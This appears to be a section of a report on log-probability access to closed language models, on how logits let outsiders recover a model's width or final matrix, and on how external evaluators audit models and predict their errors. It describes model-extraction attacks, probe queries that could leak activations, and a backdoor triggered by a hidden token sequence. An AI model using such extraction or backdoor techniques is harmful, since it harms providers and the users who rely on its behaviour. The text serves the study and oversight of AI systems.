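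OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its September 3 entry that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. The models released later that month and in October differ, as the first table shows, so access isn't simply becoming more restricted. OpenAI appears to offer log-probabilities for some of its cheaper models but not for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model before GPT-6.2.

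Older models that return log-probabilities are also disappearing. OpenAI's *Shared*, a reference page that lists model names and settings, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and the remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Several of the closed-model experiments described above used one of these two, so nobody can repeat them on the same models after that date. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no shutdown date in early October.

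### What full output distributions reveal

A model's output probabilities contain information about its design as well as its answers. The last step before the softmax multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The number d is the model's width. Every possible set of V logits is a weighted sum of W's d columns, so the logits lie in a space of at most d dimensions. A model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000.

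Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its matrix gives "Canberra" the logit h₁, "Sydney" h₂, "Melbourne" h₁ + h₂ and "Perth" h₁ − h₂. The "Melbourne" logit is always the sum of the "Canberra" and "Sydney" logits. The four logits can vary in only two independent ways, so someone who saw enough complete sets of logits could work out that the width is 2. Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much, because within each set they differ from the logits only by a constant, which adds at most one dimension.

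Two papers showed in 2024 that commercial APIs leaked details of the models behind them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to transformations that leave the outputs unchanged, for under $20 in API fees. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. Open models of that width often have around 7 billion parameters, so competitors can use a model's width to estimate its size roughly.

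The final matrix is only one layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model. But Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and told the affected companies before publishing, partly because later work might extend the method.

OpenAI responded by restricting logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the logits of tokens the customer chooses. The bias still affects which token the model picks, but it no longer changes the log-probabilities that the API returns. This restriction barely affects correctness prediction, which uses the model's unaltered probabilities. Because OpenAI addressed the leak in 2024 while still returning log-probabilities, the leak is a weak explanation for withholding them entirely on later models.

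### The case for leaving outputs open

Finlayson and colleagues describe possible defenses but judge that the leak's benefits to users and auditors outweigh its harm. The space of possible outputs differs from model to model, so a customer could use it as a signature to check which model produced an output or to detect an unannounced model change. They also argue that revealing a model's width does the provider little harm.

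If a provider changes a model without notice, a correctness predictor fitted to the old version's answers may fail on the new one. OpenAI used to return a `system_fingerprint` with each reply, which helped customers notice changes in the system running the model, but it now marks this field as deprecated. Without it, an evaluator can ask a fixed set of labelled questions every week and track the error rate, but this takes more calls and detects small changes slowly. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of each measurement is 1.5 percentage points, so one week's result cannot reliably show a one-point drop.

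The disagreement with Carlini and colleagues is mainly about how valuable the architecture is as a secret and whether better attacks will recover more than one layer. Correctness prediction doesn't depend on settling this, because none of the log-probability methods described above needs the full distribution over 100,000 tokens. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues want to preserve does require information about the whole distribution.

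### Distillation as a reason

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Providers object when a competitor does this without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. OpenAI has also offered distillation as a product since October 2024, letting customers train its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones.

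Log-probabilities would make copying cheaper for the same reason that they help an evaluator, since each one replaces many samples. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.26. A student that sees only text learns from one sampled word at a time, while a student that sees the probabilities learns from both candidates at once. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, the average loss from training on sampled words is

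E[−log q(y)] = −Σ_y p(y) log q(y)

The right side is the loss from training on the probabilities directly. Both methods therefore train the student toward the same result, but sampling adds noise. Withholding log-probabilities makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on reasoning traces generated by the full R1, which showed how well text alone can work.

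This suggests that hiding the trace protects a provider more than hiding the probabilities does. When OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding the trace. Competitive advantage plausibly includes preventing distillation, though OpenAI didn't say so.

The documentation quoted above gives no reason for restricting log-probabilities, so any explanation is an inference. One plausible reason is preventing distillation. Another is that log-probabilities for the trace would identify its tokens and so reveal the hidden text, but OpenAI could avoid this by returning them only for the answer. The company may also see little point in supporting a feature that works badly after a long trace. One forum user speculates that OpenAI had been altering the log-probabilities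 it returned to conceal special tokens, and then gave up on the feature, but nobody in the thread offers evidence for this.

### Shorter lists

Providers can return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, a middle option between text alone and full distributions. This protects the architecture well because it leaves out nearly all the vocabulary, but it protects less against distillation. In the Canberra example, the top two tokens hold 96% of the probability, so a student model would learn almost as much from them as from the whole distribution.

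The strictest version returns only the chosen token's log-probability, as GPT-5.2 did when longer lists failed. This is enough to calculate sequence probability. The evaluator can also approximate P(True) from the probability of whichever verdict the model writes. If the model writes "yes" with a probability of 0.97, "no" can have at most 0.03, so the normalized score must lie between 0.97 and 1.

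A log-probability list with only one token per position is more limiting when the evaluator needs several candidates at the same position, as in the method that averages over the ten possible digits of a written confidence score. The evaluator also can't calculate the token entropy from it. A provider worried about distillation could offer longer lists only for replies of one or two tokens, which would be enough for verdicts and confidence scores but would give someone copying the model very little text to train on.

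### Rounding

Rounding can preserve most of the ranking or destroy it, depending on the scale. Two decimal places aren't enough to rank probabilities close to 1, but log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), spread these values out.

| Probability | Rounded to two decimals | Log-probability, two decimals | Log-odds, one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9900 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.9960 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 |
| 0.9990 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.9 |
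| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.2 |

For a single score per answer, rounding can create ties but never reverses an order. If a share t of the right-wrong pairs becomes tied, and the unrounded scores ordered a share a of those pairs correctly, the AUROC falls by

t · (a − 0.5)

Suppose half of all pairs have both probabilities above 0.995, and the model orders 70% of those pairs correctly. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals makes those pairs tie, which lowers the AUROC by 0.10. If log-odds were rounded to one decimal instead, perhaps 4% of pairs would tie. Their unrounded scores would be nearly equal and might order 55% of them correctly, so the AUROC would fall by only 0.002.

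Rounding each token's log-probability also causes errors that add up over a long answer. If 100 tokens each have a log-probability of −0.004, their sum is −0.4 and the answer's probability is 0.67. Rounded to two decimals, every log-probability becomes zero and the answer's probability appears to be 1. A provider that wants to round should add up the log-probabilities first and round the total.

Rounding also protects the architecture only partly. It blurs the exact relations among the logits, but someone with enough outputs may still be able to estimate the model's width. Combining rounding with a short list of log-probabilities would protect more.

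### Answer tokens only

Providers could keep the reasoning hidden by returning log-probabilities for the answer but not the trace. But the results of Welch and colleagues suggest that answer log-probabilities alone would add little for models that reason at length.

Log-probabilities with reasoning off would be more useful combined with a follow-up question. An evaluator could let GPT-6.1 Terra reason about a problem, then send the problem and its answer in a new request with reasoning off, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "yes". If Terra does return log-probabilities in that mode, this needs one extra call that produces a single token. Terra would be a weaker judge in that mode than when it solved the problem, because it couldn't work through the problem again. There is no published test of this method on the GPT-6 models.

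GPT-6 Astra can't judge its own answers this way because its reasoning is always on. A cheaper model such as GPT-6 Luna could serve as the surrogate if it returns log-probabilities. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so a 2,000-token prompt would cost $0.0002, compared with $2 for ten extra replies from GPT-6.2 Astra. But Luna would have the usual weakness of a surrogate less capable than the model it judges.

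A provider could also run a probe on its own servers and return one score per answer. The evaluator would benefit from the activations without seeing them, and could check the score's AUROC and calibration on questions with known answers. A single score reveals far less about the architecture than a distribution does. It might still help someone copy the model, because they could use it to discard the model's mistakes before training a student model on the remaining answers.

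## What outside evaluators of closed models can establish

An evaluator without a special agreement gets the same access as any other customer. For the strongest reasoning models, that often means text, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, but no log-probabilities. This is enough to test whether a predictor catches a model's errors on one kind of question, though the number of labelled questions limits the precision of the result.

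### An audit through the public API

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use a closed model to answer questions about drug interactions, and hires an evaluator to find out whether anyone can predict the model's errors. The evaluator writes 1,000 questions with known answers and keeps them private, so the model can't have seen them in training. The model gets 900 right.

The table shows what the text-only predictors would need, including the call that produces the original answer. The costs assume 5,000 output tokens per reply and GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens.

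| Predictor | Calls per question | Total calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 1,000 | $200 |
| Text classifier or surrogate model | 1 | 1,000 | $200, plus running an open model |
| Stated confidence and agreement, two replies | 2 | 2,000 | $400 |
| BSDetector | 8 | 8,000 | Up to $1,600 |
| Agreement, ten extra replies | 11 | 11,000 | $2,200 |
| Classifier using altered prompts | About 25 | 25,000 | $5,000 |

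The labels would probably cost more than the calls to the model. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to write and check each question, 1,000 questions would take about 167 hours.

Some of these predictors need fitting. If the evaluator fits them on half the questions and tests them on the other half, the training half contains only about 50 wrong answers. A common statistical rule of thumb is to fit at most one weight for every ten cases in the rarer class, or about five weights here. That's enough to combine stated confidence, agreement and reply length. The training half is far too small to train a text classifier from scratch, since the ones described earlier were trained on 10,000 or more graded answers. The evaluator could instead take a predictor trained on other models' past results and use the 500 answers only to rescale its scores.

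### How precise the result is

Suppose the fitted predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 on the test half. The standard error depends mostly on the number of wrong answers, because they are the rarer class. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it is about

√(0.047 · (1/n_right + 1/n_wrong))

The 0.047 arises because the pairs aren't independent. Two right answers both score higher than the same wrong answer with probability 0.687, compared with 0.80², or 0.64, for two independent comparisons.

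| Test set | Right | Wrong | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the questions | 450 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| All the questions | 900 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| All the questions, model 97% accurate | 970 | 30 | 0.040 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| One topic with 100 questions | 90 | 10 | 0.072 | 0.66 to 0.94 |

If a predictor needs no fitting, the evaluator can test it on all 1,000 questions. For a fitted predictor, the evaluator can come close to this with cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts and scores each part with a predictor fitted on the other four.

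If two predictors run on the same 500 answers and their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the estimates also has a standard error of 0.032, so it has to exceed about 0.06 to be distinguishable from chance. BEATRICE's leads over its best competitors were all smaller than that, and establishing some of them took much larger test sets. The third row also means that audits get less precise as models improve, unless the evaluator writes harder questions.

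The hospitals care more about errors among the answers they would accept. Suppose the evaluator sets a threshold on the training half, the predictor accepts 300 of the 500 test answers, and three of those 300 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2.6%. Even with no errors, that upper limit would be 1%.

### When the model changes

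An unannounced update can make a predictor fail even if it improves the model. Suppose the hospitals accept every answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.95. With the old version, they accept 600 of 1,000 answers, and six of those are wrong. The new version answers 930 questions correctly instead of 900, but further post-training has also made it state high confidence more often. The hospitals now accept 900 answers, of which 45 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers rises from 1% to 5% even though overall accuracy has risen by three percentage points.

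If the hospitals tracked only accuracy, this update would look like an improvement. They could detect the problem without any labels by tracking the share of answers above the threshold, which has risen from 60% to 90%. With 200 new questions, the standard error of that share is only about 3.5 percentage points.

Other changes do not affect the distribution of scores. If the error rate among accepted answers rose from 1% to 2% and nothing else changed, the hospitals would need to check roughly 800 accepted answers to have a good chance of noticing. If a provider offers dated versions of a model, users can avoid the problem by using one until the provider retires it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside researchers need continued access to superseded versions to repeat each other's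 tests.

### Claims the audit supports

The evaluator can report how well each predictor ranked the answers, how often the accepted answers were wrong, and how uncertain both figures are. These results apply to one version of the model, one prompt and questions like the 1,000 in the test. They don't extend to other hospital tasks, such as summarizing patient notes.

The AUROC is also a lower limit on how predictable the errors are, because someone may find a better predictor. A result near 0.5 would mean that these predictors failed, not that the errors are unpredictable or that the model's activations contain nothing useful.

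Charnock and colleagues, who are concerned with dangerous capabilities, point out that testing only the public product can mislead an evaluator, because its guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do. For the hospitals, testing the public product is mostly an advantage, since their staff will use it with those guardrails.

### What the rules and standards ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists logits and activations as examples of adequate access for evaluators (safety chapter, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5). This is much more access than the public has. Providers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

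The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what access is appropriate for a given evaluation. Under the Code, appropriate measures may reflect best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match these standards.

| Level | Model access | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, raw reasoning traces, versions saved during training, versions without safety training, and the option of switching off safety filters | Best practice |
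| AL2 | The above, plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning and the safety filters' responses | State of the art |
| AL3 | The above, plus all activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning toward any chosen objective | More innovative |

Each level also includes information about the model and at least 20 business days for testing. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They consider AL3 beyond current practice because nobody had piloted white-box access for outside evaluators on a closed model by January 2026. They based the levels on public information and acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

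Even AL1 goes beyond text-only access, because it lets evaluators see the raw trace and test whether a judge reading it can predict errors. However, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, for the Royal United Services Institute, RUSI) adopts the same three levels but puts the raw trace in AL2.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Under that wording, the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Text is enough to test whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors, but testing whether activations would predict them better requires access to the activations.

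Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can run its own evaluation of a model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission had drafted rules for using these powers by April 2026. In the United States, Illinois will require large AI developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

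These rules mostly concern severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model, and whether companies follow their own safety procedures. A provider could comply with all these rules without helping anyone predict whether an ordinary answer is right.

### What evaluators received

In 2025, outside evaluators usually got text output, sometimes with the reasoning trace, and had little time for testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 business days given in the Code. A week is long enough to make 25,000 calls but not to write and check many new questions.

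OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic also let the two government institutes test several versions of their safety filters and see the filters' scores.

Outsiders sometimes had to rely on a company's word or on evidence the public couldn't see. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, but readers of the report couldn't check any of it.

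### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. That description does not include logits or activations. The agreements that followed were more specific.

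| Evaluator | Company | Access described | Logits or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools on a par with the company's own risk staff | Not mentioned |
| METR | OpenAI | Sampling from versions of a model saved during its largest reinforcement learning run, plus outputs and monitoring records from that run | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Querying versions saved during training, relevant code and data, and reasoning traces | Not mentioned |
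| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Activations implied |

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers and office space in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The architecture exception could limit METR's use of probes, because a raw activation vector reveals the model's width. A tool that returned only a probe's scores would not reveal it, but the published terms don't cover either kind of access.

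According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on November 16, are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of what assessors may see, which includes source code, saved versions of models and training data. Someone with all of these and enough computing power could obtain logits and activations, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed to for its project. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty,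 but not merely because the information is unfavorable.

Goodfire's project comes closest to full access. Its researchers will use internal signals from training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. However, the project's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares the arrangement to contract work.

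Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In October, METR had described a more ambitious ideal in which it would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

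### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues make the general argument for deeper access. An evaluator who only sends prompts can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the evaluator's own assumptions influence which ones get tried. Explanations based on inputs and outputs alone may also misidentify what caused a behavior. With the weights, an evaluator can search for failures more efficiently, inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have information beyond the model itself, such as how the developer trained it.

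The argument for access to a model's internal state is strongest for rare or hidden behavior. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so sampling random prompts would almost certainly never find the right one. Reading or altering the model's internal state might reveal the behavior without the trigger.

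Predicting whether a given answer is right doesn't involve that kind of search, because the evaluator already has the question and the answer. Evidence that white-box methods find hidden behaviors therefore doesn't show that they predict ordinary errors much better than text-only methods do. Only direct comparisons of predictors can justify using activations to predict correctness, and only the providers can currently make those comparisons for closed frontier models.

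### Security and staff time

Hurel and colleagues mapped types of access against security risks, using three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

| Risk | Querying the model, including logits | Reading internals, including activations and weights |
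|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High |
| Reconstructing the model's capabilities | Low | Medium |
| Bypassing safety controls | High | Medium |
| Harmful use of the model's capabilities | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |

These groupings are too broad to show whether a correctness predictor is safe. Logits share a column with ordinary text, so the matrix doesn't show how much risk they add. Activations share a column with weights, which is rated high for theft because someone could copy the weights. That risk wouldn't arise if the provider ran the probe itself. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had support from Google, call their ratings indicative and open to change.

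They recommend controls rather than a general ban on access. These include environments that block exports, interfaces limited to the agreed task, logs of each session and credentials that expire automatically. Access that lets an evaluator modify the model carries the most risk in their matrix, and predicting correctness doesn't require it.

The other objection is that staff must spend time building these safeguards, supervising the evaluators and answering their questions, often shortly before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using common standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessments as a complement to a company's own testing, so it expects outsiders to take over only a limited share of that testing.

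### Probes that the provider runs

In the hospital audit, a probe run by the provider might work as follows:

1. The evaluator sends the provider 500 questions with the model's answers and their correctness labels, and specifies the kind of probe to fit.
2. The provider runs the model on this text, saves the activations and fits the probe.
3. The evaluator sends the other 500 questions and answers without labels.
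4. The provider returns one score per answer, and the evaluator calculates the AUROC.

Keeping the test labels private prevents the provider from fitting the probe to them. If the scores rank the answers well, the evaluator can conclude that the provider has some way to predict these errors.

To conclude that the information came from the activations, the evaluator has to trust the provider more. The provider could instead have asked a stronger model to check the answers, and the evaluator would see only a high AUROC. A low AUROC is just as ambiguous, because a provider that wanted to show that activations add little could pick a poor layer or run a different version of the model from the one customers use.

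An evaluator can partly check whether the provider is fitting the requested probe by sending several training sets with randomly shuffled labels. Probes fitted to these sets should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on average. If the scores still separate right from wrong answers, the provider isn't fitting the requested probe. But a provider with a strong model could notice that the labels make no sense and return random scores.

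The provider also has to keep evaluators from choosing the probe's weights, because evaluators who chose them could read the activations one by one. For the activations (0.8, −1.3, 0.1), a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and no constant returns sigmoid(0.8), or 0.69, and reversing the sigmoid gives back 0.8. A model with a width of 8,192 would need 8,192 such probes to reveal the whole vector. The provider can prevent this by fitting the weights itself and keeping them secret. Enough fitted probes could still reveal the width, for the same reason that full sets of logits do. The provider would therefore also need to cap the number of probes, but an audit like this one needs only a few.

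The evaluator may also want protection, since a provider that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Secure enclaves are protected areas of a processor that can also prove which code they ran. In principle, they could hide both the questions from the provider and the weights from the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations.

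Embedded evaluators could remove most of these doubts more simply by fitting the probe themselves on the company's machines, checking which model they were using, and publishing only the AUROC and its uncertainty. None of the agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic lists this kind of test as an aim.
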